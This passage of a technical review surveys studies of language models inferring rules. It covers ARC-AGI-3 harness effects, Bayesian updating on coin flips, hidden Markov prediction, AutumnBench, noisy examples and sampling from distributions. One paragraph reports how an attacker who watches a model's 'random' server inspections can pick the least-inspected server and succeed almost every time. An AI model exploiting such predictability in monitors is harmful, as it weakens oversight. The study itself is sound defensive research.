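Forcing the models to explore raised the average number of different probes from 34 to 54 but did not improve the scores, while giving them evidence did. Wang, Lai and colleagues infer that models can learn from good evidence but are bad at choosing informative probes. However, they did not measure the quality of the probes, and the extra evidence might help even a model that had chosen its probes well, because it consisted of real cases, which resemble the ones that count towards the score.

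The inference also seems to conflict with the equation study, where models failed even with well-designed measurements. The models in AdaExploreBench were mostly newer, and the prompt listed the four possible types of rule, so turning evidence into a rule was probably easier for them.

When the rule changed, the scores of the six models that had learned something fell by 27 points on average. By the end, all six still scored 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

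Because the rules are deterministic, a model that repeats an old probe and gets a different result can tell that the rule has changed. Models tended to identify the change better in runs where they repeated more probes, but GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per run. It gave the same description of the rule before and after the change in 66% of its runs, compared with 36% across all the models.

Models were also better at detecting that a new factor mattered than that an old factor's effect had reversed. In the example, they might identify humidity but still treat large batches as needing more inspection. Detecting the reversal requires establishing the factor's original direction and then checking it again, so a model that got either step wrong would miss it.

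### ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It replaces the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number used by people who were also seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. People can solve all the games, but few match the baseline on every level, so the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games by OpenAI's estimate.

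Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games that are not public, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only notes it has saved. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

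Newer models show the same gap. These are the figures from September and from the results that Faisal reported in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It doesn't list the harness, but scores so far above the standard ones presumably come from adapters.

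### Memory as part of induction

OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. Bigio and Sanders identify two causes in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). First, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Second, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so about 42 screens would fit at one character per cell.

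Keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing earlier context (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of deleting it raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

Dropping old screens destroys evidence. If the model learned on its fifth move that red blocks are deadly and that move has been dropped, it may have to use more actions to find out again. Deleting the reasoning leaves the evidence intact, so an ideal reasoner could work everything out again from the record of moves, but a real model does this slowly and unreliably. The record shows that the player moved left and hit a wall, but not that it was testing whether the wall was solid, or which hypotheses the result eliminated. In Bayesian terms, the posterior after one observation should be the prior for the next, but a model that loses its conclusions has to start again from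 its original prior on every move.

GPT-6 Astra's results fit this account. In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, perhaps because extra reasoning partly made up for the missing memory. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. At that setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit may have come from keeping a better history of the game.

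OpenAI argues that the standard harness leaves out features its models rely on in ordinary use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results that its official scores use one standard harness, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and which score is fairer depends on the question being asked. The adapter result shows what Astra can infer with its usual memory, while the standard result also depends on how well a model decides what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at deciding what to write down than GPT-6.2 Astra, though it scores slightly lower on ARC Prize's list.

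Memory can also be an explicit theory of the game. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, required something similar from earlier models. Their harness has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. This is the propose-and-test procedure described earlier, except that the examples come from the model's own actions. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran poorly played games at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

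Frieder's agent uses an open-weight model and keeps its memory in files. It tests hypotheses with short sequences of actions and records which rules it has confirmed and which it has rejected. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, where entries run on a single graphics processor without internet access. The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games.

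Records like these help as long as the rule stays the same. In AdaExploreBench, keeping old cases visible helped most models but made Qwen3.8-27B worse. Qwen made far fewer probes of its own and apparently kept trusting cases from before the rule changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model on AdaExploreBench, has only 35% on ARC Prize's list, while GPT-6.1 Sol, whose predecessor Gemini beat on AdaExploreBench, has 96%. Those two scores may come from different harnesses, but doing well at learning a game with fixed rules evidently does not guarantee doing well at noticing when the rules have changed.

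## Inferring rules when outcomes are random

A single counterexample is enough to refute a deterministic rule. In the earlier examples, 25+13=40 refuted "ordinary sum plus 22", and a yes for 1-2-3 refuted "even numbers rising by two". In a stochastic task, the same input can give different outcomes, so the evidence is rarely that decisive. One tail refutes the rule that a coin always lands heads, but no number of flips can refute the rule that it lands heads 70% of the time. Ten tails in a row would have a probability of 0.3¹⁰ under that rule, or about 1 in 170,000, which would make the rule much less probable than its rivals but not rule it out.

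### How evidence about a coin adds up

Suppose we want to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Each head is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable if the coin is biased, and each tail is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as probable. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3

The flips favour the biased coin by about 2.3 to 1. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten flips about 17% of the time. With 70 heads in 100 flips the proportion is the same, but there are ten times as many flips, so the ratio is

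(1.4⁷ × 0.6³)¹⁰ ≈ 3,700

Someone who first thought a fair coin ten times as probable as the biased one should still favour the fair coin by about 4.4 to 1 after the 10 flips, but should favour the biased coin by about 370 to 1 after the 100 flips.

An observation can still refute a random rule outright if the rule gives it a probability of zero. For example, rolling a seven rules out an ordinary six-sided die, no matter how the die is loaded.

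In practice a coin could have any bias, not just one of two. A convenient prior for this case is the Beta distribution, in which the probability density of a bias θ is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. After k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(k + a) / (n + a + b)

The numbers a and b work like heads and tails that the learner imagines having seen before the first flip. With a = b = 1, every bias is equally probable at the start. Here is what three learners predict for a coin that lands heads in exactly 20% of its flips:

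| Prior | Before any flips | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 20.1% |
| Beta(7, 3) | 70.0% | 45.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% |
| Beta(70, 30) | 70.0% | 65.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The last two learners start with the same prediction, but the third changes it much more slowly. All three predictions eventually approach 20%. We can therefore test a language model by adding flips to its prompt and comparing its predictions with the formula's.

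### Coin flips in the prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports such a test on small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the models instead of collecting samples. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads on average over 50 phrasings of the question. This bias may partly reflect how often each word appears in ordinary text. Some of the models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which suggests that "tails" is the rarer word.

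The researchers then stated the coin's bias in the prompt, which made the task deductive because the models were given the random rule. The stated bias had little effect on models without instruction training, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever its value. Instruction-trained versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%.

Examples worked better. Three flips in the prompt brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, and more flips brought them closer still, but the predictions did not fully match the bias even with 100. In MatheMagic, by contrast, one sentence stating the rule usually helped more than hundreds of examples. Larger models had no advantage in using the flips, and in a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was mostly worse at it than the smaller ones.

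To see how the models updated, the researchers changed the coin halfway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. A learner using the formula above would count all 100 flips equally and end up predicting about 50% heads. The models adapted faster, and their predictions were closer to those of a learner that multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new flip. This learner follows the ordinary formula when γ is 1. A smaller γ gives older flips less weight, and the total weight of the evidence levels off at 1/(1 − γ) flips.

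| Model | γ, base version | Flips' worth of evidence | γ, instruction-trained version | Flips' worth of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

The paper concludes that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most deviations come from poor priors instead of faulty updates. It describes the discounting of earlier flips as slight, but for some models it is severe. With a γ of 0.47, more than half the weight falls on the most recent flip. Discounting makes sense if the coin might change, but with a fixed coin it discards evidence, which may be why 100 flips were not enough. The paper also suggests that instruction training shortens a model's memory, but this holds for only two of the three pairs in the table.

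The experiment bears on an earlier theory of why examples in a prompt help. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that models perform implicit Bayesian inference. Documents tend to stay on one subject and in one style, so a model trained to predict text benefits from inferring what kind of document it is reading. Given examples in a prompt, the model would similarly infer what process produced them and predict accordingly. The theory concerns how the predictions behave and doesn't require the model to calculate a posterior explicitly. Coin flips are a good way to test the theory because we can compute the correct posterior exactly, which is seldom possible for ordinary text.

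### Processes with a hidden state

In many random processes, earlier outcomes help predict later ones. For example, a dealer might have two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. After each flip, the dealer has a 95% chance of keeping the same coin and otherwise secretly swaps it for the other. We see only the results of the flips. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects what we see.

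To predict the next flip, we have to keep track of which coin the dealer is probably holding. Suppose we start with no idea and see heads, heads, tails:

1. After the first head, the heads-favouring coin has a probability of 90%. Allowing for a swap lowers this to 86%, and the next flip lands heads with a probability of 79%.
2. After the second head, the same steps give that coin 93% and the next head 85%.
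3. After the tail, that coin falls to 60%, and the next flip lands heads with a probability of 58%.

So heads is still the better guess after the tail. But even someone who knew the whole rule and which coin the dealer had just used would guess right only 86% of the time. A fair test therefore has to compare a model with the best possible prediction.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, made this comparison in 234 settings with 2 to 64 hidden states or symbols. They gave open-weight Qwen and Llama models only a sequence of up to 2,048 observations from each process and tested their predictions of the next one. In many settings, the models were nearly as accurate as an algorithm that knew the true probabilities. The probabilities they assigned also approached the right distribution, so they were doing more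 than picking the most likely symbol. The models outperformed standard statistical methods that had to learn from the same sequence, including one that knew the number of hidden states.

The models did best on processes with low entropy and fast mixing. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is 0 if the dealer's coins always land the same way and the swaps follow a fixed pattern, and greatest if every outcome is equally likely. Mixing is fast if the current state soon stops affecting the probabilities of later states, as it would if the dealer swapped coins more often. With higher entropy or slower mixing, the models needed more observations and their final accuracy was further below the best possible. When the researchers held entropy constant, the number of states and symbols did not affect how quickly the models learned.

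This comes close to varying randomness alone, because the task stays the same while the process ranges from deterministic to fully random. The process generally becomes harder to learn as randomness increases, though not at every step. Some of the difficulty comes from the data, since in the settings where the models failed, the algorithm that knew the true probabilities also became less accurate and needed a longer history.

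### Predicting a process without knowing its rule

We could also have predicted the flip after heads, heads, tails by finding every place in a long record of flips where those three outcomes occurred in a row and counting how often a head came next. The answer would be the same 58%. But these counts don't represent the two coins or the dealer, so we could not use them to work out how often the dealer swaps or what would happen if the swapping stopped.

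Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 open-weight language models of up to 8 billion parameters with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models to find out which kind of method the language models use. No single algorithm matched the language models' predictions in every case. The clearest mismatch was an algorithm that explicitly estimates the probabilities of the hidden process, because it learned from short sequences in a way the language models did not.

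The researchers then ran Qwen3-1.7B on one sequence, overwrote part of its internal state with values corresponding to another sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed to match the second sequence. The check was needed because information can be present in a model without affecting its output. In OLMo-2-1B, for example, they could read the correct probabilities of the hidden states, but overwriting them did not steer the predictions.

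The internal values that most affected Qwen's output resembled those of a method that predicts from a short window of recent observations. One version of this method adds up a separate contribution from each position in the window. With eight symbols and a window of four, it weighs only 4 × 8 = 32 inputs, whereas a table of every possible window would have 8⁴ = 4,096 entries. When the latest observation nearly revealed the hidden state, the values of a simpler method that uses only that observation had almost as much influence. When the observations were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, the simpler method's values were still present but had essentially no effect on the output.

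Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use approximations based on a limited window, even where a longer history would improve the predictions. This is compatible with the near-optimal accuracy they found in 2025, because a short window loses little accuracy when a process mixes fast. Good prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred the underlying rule, and neither study asked the models to state one. A model can also describe a pattern correctly but predict it inaccurately. After being fine-tuned on coin flips, GPT-4 could say which coins were biased but exaggerated the biases in its predictions.

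### AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models that can act in an environment, unlike those in the experiments above, which only observed. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some based on board games and others on processes such as plant growth. Seventeen of the 43 are stochastic.

A player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tests:

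- Masked frames: watch a sequence with part of the grid hidden towards the end, and choose from six options what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
- Change detection: play in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through, and identify the first step at which the change shows.
- Planning: bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without resetting.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each of the 129 problems. Five reasoning models from 2025 each tried every problem once, and the researchers later added Claude Opus 4.6.

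| Model | Overall | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (added later) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |

The human score was 90.2%. Guessing would get 16.7% on masked frames, so the weakest model barely beat chance there. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026, so these results may be a poor guide to how the newest models perform.

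Surprisingly, the five original models did significantly better in the stochastic worlds than in the deterministic ones, while people did almost equally well in both. This seems to contradict the results with hidden Markov models. But the stochastic and deterministic groups contain different worlds, so randomness is not the only difference between them.

Warrier and colleagues' labels for their worlds suggest that the deterministic group is harder for reasons other than determinism. Three worlds depend on a logical rule that the player has to work out, two have a hidden state that changes by itself, and seven require several steps of reasoning. Eleven of these twelve worlds are deterministic. Of the remaining 31, 15 are deterministic and 16 are stochastic. A better comparison would use two versions of each world, for instance one where an object moves at random and one where it follows a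 fixed route.

The tests also avoid much of what is difficult about random rules. In the masked-frame test, only one of the six options can be right, regardless of how the random events turn out. In change detection, the change counts as visible only when something happens that was impossible under the old rules. A player therefore only has to look for an event that breaks the old rules, as in a deterministic world, and never has to decide whether a run of unusual events is just chance. Luck can help in planning, where a program that pressed keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 40% of the time on average, more often than any of the five original models.

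The equal human scores could easily hide differences in difficulty. To allow for people who made little effort, the researchers used the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem. In planning, where an attempt scores either 0 or 1, a problem that five of the 20 people solve therefore gets the same human score as one that everybody solves.

Warrier and colleagues gave a conventional program the code of every world and had it simulate each one up to 10,000 times. Even with the exact rules, the program did significantly worse than people on all three tests, partly because of randomness. If an object moves at random in one of four directions at each step, only about one simulation in a million will reproduce ten steps of what it actually did.

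### Resets, waiting and changes of mind

When exploring, people reset every world at least once and then tended to repeat nearly the same actions as before, as an experimenter does when changing one detail at a time. On a scale where 1 means the actions before and after the reset were identical, people averaged 0.64 and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset 31 of the 43 worlds at all. The models also seldom chose to do nothing for a step, which is the simplest way to see what a world does by itself.

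Both actions are especially useful when the rules may be random. If a player resets and repeats the same actions but gets a different result, something other than those actions must have affected the outcome. Without a reset, it is hard to tell randomness from a rule that depends on what happened earlier. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that resets improve performance, since good players may reset more often.

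In one stochastic world, Claude 4 Sonnet replaced each refuted deterministic rule with another, without considering that the movement it saw might be random. The grid contained a blue cell that apparently wandered at random. After trying each arrow key, the model noted that the left key moved the cell right and the other three moved it left. Its notes don't mention using the wait action. In the test, the cell moved although nobody was pressing anything, and the model described first a downward pull, then an oscillation and then a steady upward movement.

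Warrier and colleagues report that the models more often failed to revise their rules at all. Even when the models detected that the test contradicted what they had learned while exploring, they tended to base their answers on the old rules, especially in the masked-frame test.

### Programs that assume the world is deterministic

The propose-and-test procedure described earlier has a similar weakness, because it can reject a correct rule when outcomes are random. If a zombie in a game moves towards the player 70% of the time, the program "move towards the player" has only a 2.8% chance of matching ten moves in a row. Revising the program after each mismatch would add exceptions for chance events.

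*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a method that uses likelihoods instead. It learns the rules of a version of Crafter, a survival game with tools to make and zombies that move partly at random. A language model plays a single game without being given its specific rules, then writes many small laws to explain the changes that occurred. Each law can give probabilities for several outcomes.

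Many of these laws are wrong, so OneLife gives each law i a weight θᵢ and combines their predictions for an outcome v:

p(v) ∝ p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Suppose a law gives a zombie a 70% chance of moving left and a 30% chance of moving right. OneLife raises each probability to the power of the law's weight. A weight of 0 turns both into 1, so the law has no influence. A weight of 2 changes the odds from 70:30 to 49:9, a more confident prediction. OneLife chooses the weights that make the observed game as probable as possible, so a zombie moving right counts against this law but doesn't eliminate it.

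To test what the methods had learned, Khan and colleagues mixed the game's true next state with 6 to 10 altered versions that break the game's rules. They also counted how many edits it would take to turn each method's prediction into the true state.

| Method | Ranks the true state first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by an earlier method | 10.8% | 10.6 |
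| OneLife's laws, without learned weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

WorldCoder, an earlier method, writes one program that assumes a deterministic world. Its predictions needed far fewer edits than random ones, so it had learned something, but it never ranked the true state first, probably because it predicts exactly one next state. If a single zombie moves differently from the prediction, the program rules out the true state along with the altered ones.

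The comparison doesn't isolate the assumption of determinism, because WorldCoder also writes one large program instead of many small laws. The effect of the weights is clearer, since learning them raised the share of correct rankings from 13.0% to 18.7%, though it did not reduce the number of edits. OneLife still failed to recognize the true state more than four times out of five. It was better at comparing plans, such as whether or not to make a sword before fighting zombies. In three scenarios, the plan that did better in its simulated games also did better in the real game.

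### When some of the examples are wrong

A rule can also be deterministic while the data contain random errors. A counterexample might then be a mistake, so it no longer refutes the rule. Suppose each example has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and two rules are equally probable before the data are seen. If one fits nine of ten examples and the other fits seven, the first becomes at least 81 times as probable as the second, because each extra example it fits multiplies the odds by at least 0.9/0.1, or 9. A rule that fits all ten may be worse than either if it treats the error as a special case.

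Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, tested this by giving models ten examples of a rule and corrupting up to three of them. The prompt warned that some examples might be wrong. The models had to write the rule as a Python function, without reasoning first, and a task counted as solved if the function was right on all ten new cases. These are the results for the Caesar cipher and for rules that transform lists of numbers:

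| Model and task | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cipher | 68.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cipher | 28.7% | 32.0% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, cipher | 50.0% | 24.3% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, lists | 31.3% | 28.4% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% |

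This tests the effect of randomness more directly than AutumnBench does, because the tasks are the same in every column. On lists, all three models did worse with each increase in errors. On the cipher, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy collapsed, while GPT-4o did slightly better with a few errors than with none. Errors may do less damage on the cipher because the researchers replaced individual letters, and any intact letters in a word still show the shift.

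Every prompt had ten examples, so a prompt with three wrong examples had only seven right ones. Giving the models those seven alone would show how much of the decline comes from the wrong examples misleading them and how much from having less evidence.

Average accuracy also hides changes in which tasks a model solves. Li and colleagues report a case in which adding errors left accuracy unchanged, but the outcome was the same for only 70% of tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the model must have stopped solving 15 and started solving 15 others. They take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but some of the change may be ordinary variation, since a model can solve different tasks on two runs with identical prompts.

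They also propose coping with errors by adapting the propose-and-test procedure. The model suggests rules from both the full set of examples and several random subsets, and a rule only has to fit a chosen share of the examples. The subsets help because some may contain no errors. If one of ten examples is wrong, a random subset of five has a 50% chance of being error-free, and six such subsets will almost certainly include an error-free one. If three are wrong, the chance per subset falls to 8%, and the chance that at least one of six is error-free is only about 41%.

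With 10% of the examples wrong, the method gave the best or joint best result in 13 of 14 comparisons. Its largest gain was on base-8 addition, where the wrong examples were ordinary base-10 sums. GPT-4o solved 51% of those tasks with the method and 8% with a chain of thought alone. But it solved only 19% in base 9 and 5% in base 7 with the same share of wrong examples, so errors in the data can't explain the difference. GPT-4o has probably seen far more arithmetic in base 8 than in base 7 or 9 during training, because programmers use base 8.

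## Producing random outcomes from a known distribution

Suppose a prompt states that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and instructs the model to flip it once. This is the deductive counterpart of inferring a coin's bias from its flips, because the prompt gives the bias. No single answer is right or wrong, so the model has applied the rule correctly only if about 70% of its answers are "heads" over many separate calls.

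### Measuring the error

Total variation distance measures how far the model's frequencies are from the stated ones. If p(x) is the share of answers that are x and q(x) is the stated probability of x, then

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

A model that always answers "heads" for the 0.7 coin has an error of

½ (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3

We halve the sum because every surplus of heads is also a shortage of tails, so the sum counts each error twice. The distance runs from 0, when the frequencies match exactly, to 1, when the two distributions have no outcome in common. Repeating one answer produces a larger error when the target distribution is closer to uniform. A model that always says "3" when asked for a random number from 1 to 5 has an error of 0.8. Even a perfect sampler seldom scores exactly 0. With 200 flips of the 0.7 coin, its average error would be about 0.03.

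### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested ten prompts with GPT-4o on five distributions. Eight of the prompts asked for one outcome per call, and the researchers made 200 calls for each distribution. The other two asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, either as a list of 20 outcomes or as probabilities from which an ordinary program then sampled. The table shows the error for seven of the ten prompts.

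| Prompt | 1 to 5, equally likely | Fair coin | 70/30 | 40/10/0/10/40 | 50/20/10/10/10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome, plain request | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| One outcome, warned about the bias | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| One outcome, after 20 examples | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| One outcome, step-by-step reasoning | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
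| One outcome, via a random number | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| List of 20 outcomes | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Probabilities, program draws | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The other three prompts, which reworded the request or told GPT-4o how often it had given each answer, averaged between 0.47 and 0.50. A model that always gave a single most likely outcome would average 0.54, so the plain request did hardly better than that.

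GPT-4o's answers did depend on the instruction, though. When the researchers swapped the probabilities of A and B in the 70/30 task, all 200 answers changed from A to B. In another task, the target distribution gave 1 and 5 a probability of 50% each and 2, 3 and 4 a probability of zero. GPT-4o avoided the zero-probability numbers but answered 1 every time.

The descriptions are less impressive because the prompt already contained the probabilities, so the model could copy them. The lists are not random samples either, since GPT-4o wrote its 20 outcomes in almost the same order every time, alternating heads and tails for the fair coin. When Jang and colleagues asked for a "list" of one outcome, the error rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60.

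In a harder test with 100 opinion-survey questions, GPT-4o had to supply the distribution of Americans' answers from its own knowledge. Describing the distribution was still more accurate than sampling from it. GPT-4o's direct estimates were 0.22 away from the real survey results, while the pooled answers it gave as 100 different personas, one per call, were 0.46 away.

Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same trouble with plain requests, missing the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 had the smallest error of the five on the 70/30 task, at 0.13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 all 200 times it was asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

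### Supplying the random number

A standard way to simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is to draw a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then answer "heads" if u is below 0.7 and "tails" otherwise. Once u is drawn, the answer follows by deduction, so 0.62 gives heads and 0.85 gives tails. Heads comes up 70% of the time because u has a 70% chance of falling below 0.7.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, separated generating a random number from converting it into a sample by putting a random number u in the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted these numbers into digits from 0 to 9 so well that a statistical test could not distinguish the results from the target distribution. The normal distribution requires a harder calculation, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters succeeded. Without a supplied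 number, Qwen3 and Gemini models failed even on the digits, and a larger model or a different temperature did not fix this. They also failed when they had to make up the starting number themselves.

In one prompt, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down its own random number u and then convert it into an answer. In the 70/30 task, every u that GPT-4o wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the correct answer was always the likelier option, and GPT-4o gave it all 200 times. Its deduction was correct every time, but its numbers covered too narrow a range to ever produce the less likely option. Its deduction was worst on two targets with five possible answers, where its answer matched its own u in only 20% and 37.5% of calls.

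Attackers can exploit predictable choices. Gu, De and colleagues asked models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. If each server has a 25% chance of inspection, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time whichever one they choose. But an attacker who has watched the model and chooses the server it inspects least would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

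### Many samples in one reply

How well a model samples from a distribution depends heavily on the format of the request. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, draw 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, both in a single reply and in 1,000 separate calls. They then tested statistically whether the numbers could plausibly have come from the target distribution.

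With separate calls, ten of the eleven models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other passed only on a 0.7 coin. With a single reply, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six. On the 0.7 coin, seven models had errors between 0.29 and 0.32 with separate calls, about what they would get by always giving the more likely outcome. With a single reply, no model's error exceeded 0.16.

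A model writing a list can compensate for the numbers it has already used. This brings how often each number appears overall closer to the target distribution, but it doesn't necessarily make the list more random. Gu, De and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists of digits tended to repeat every ten entries, and that the first entry was still biased. Compensating also gets harder as the list grows. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for up to 2,000 numbers in one reply, the error rose once the list was longer than about 1,000.

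Zhao and colleagues also report that models did worse as the distributions became more complex, from simple ones such as the coin to those with several parameters or frequent extreme values. Their distance measure exaggerates this trend because it is in the same units as the numbers, so it tends to be larger for more spread-out distributions. The pass rates also don't follow the trend consistently. In single replies, no model passed on the binomial, Poisson or exponential distributions, which are all in the middle group, while at least one passed on four of the eight in the hardest group.

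Models can produce similar lists from very different probabilities. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 put nearly all the probability on one number at each step of a list, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small spread it more widely. For a 10/70/10/10 target, the finished lists had average errors of about 0.23 for models that concentrated their probability and 0.16 for those that spread it. GPT-4o can therefore spread its probability when writing a list, though it concentrates almost all of it on one answer in a single call.

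### Stochastic or deterministic choices

A model might choose at random or calculate one best answer each time. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tried to tell these apart with a chain of questions. Each prompt gives the result of 10 coin flips, say 3 heads, and the model predicts the number of heads in 100 flips. If it predicts 30, a program simulates 10 new flips with a 30% chance of heads and puts the result in the next prompt.

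If the model always repeats the observed proportion, the number of heads will wander until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Since the expected number of heads is the same in every round, a chain that starts at 3 will end at 10 in 30% of runs and at 0 in the other 70%. If the model instead draws its estimate at random from a posterior, the starting point gradually loses its influence and the chain settles into a distribution that reflects the model's prior.

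GPT-4o-mini's chains ended almost exactly as the fixed rule predicts, although the temperature setting allowed random variation. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same distribution wherever they started. In a similar chain of questions about a man's life expectancy, the starting point did not affect the final distribution for any model, and Cui and Yu concluded that all the models were choosing stochastically on this task.

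That conclusion is too strong. If a model always answered "80", the chain would immediately stop depending on its starting point, because the program would always draw the next age from the same range. Cui and Yu consider this kind of objection but think such a result usually indicates a prior. However, a model can have a prior and still give the same answer every time. Repeating an identical prompt, as Jang and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

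### Why one answer takes over

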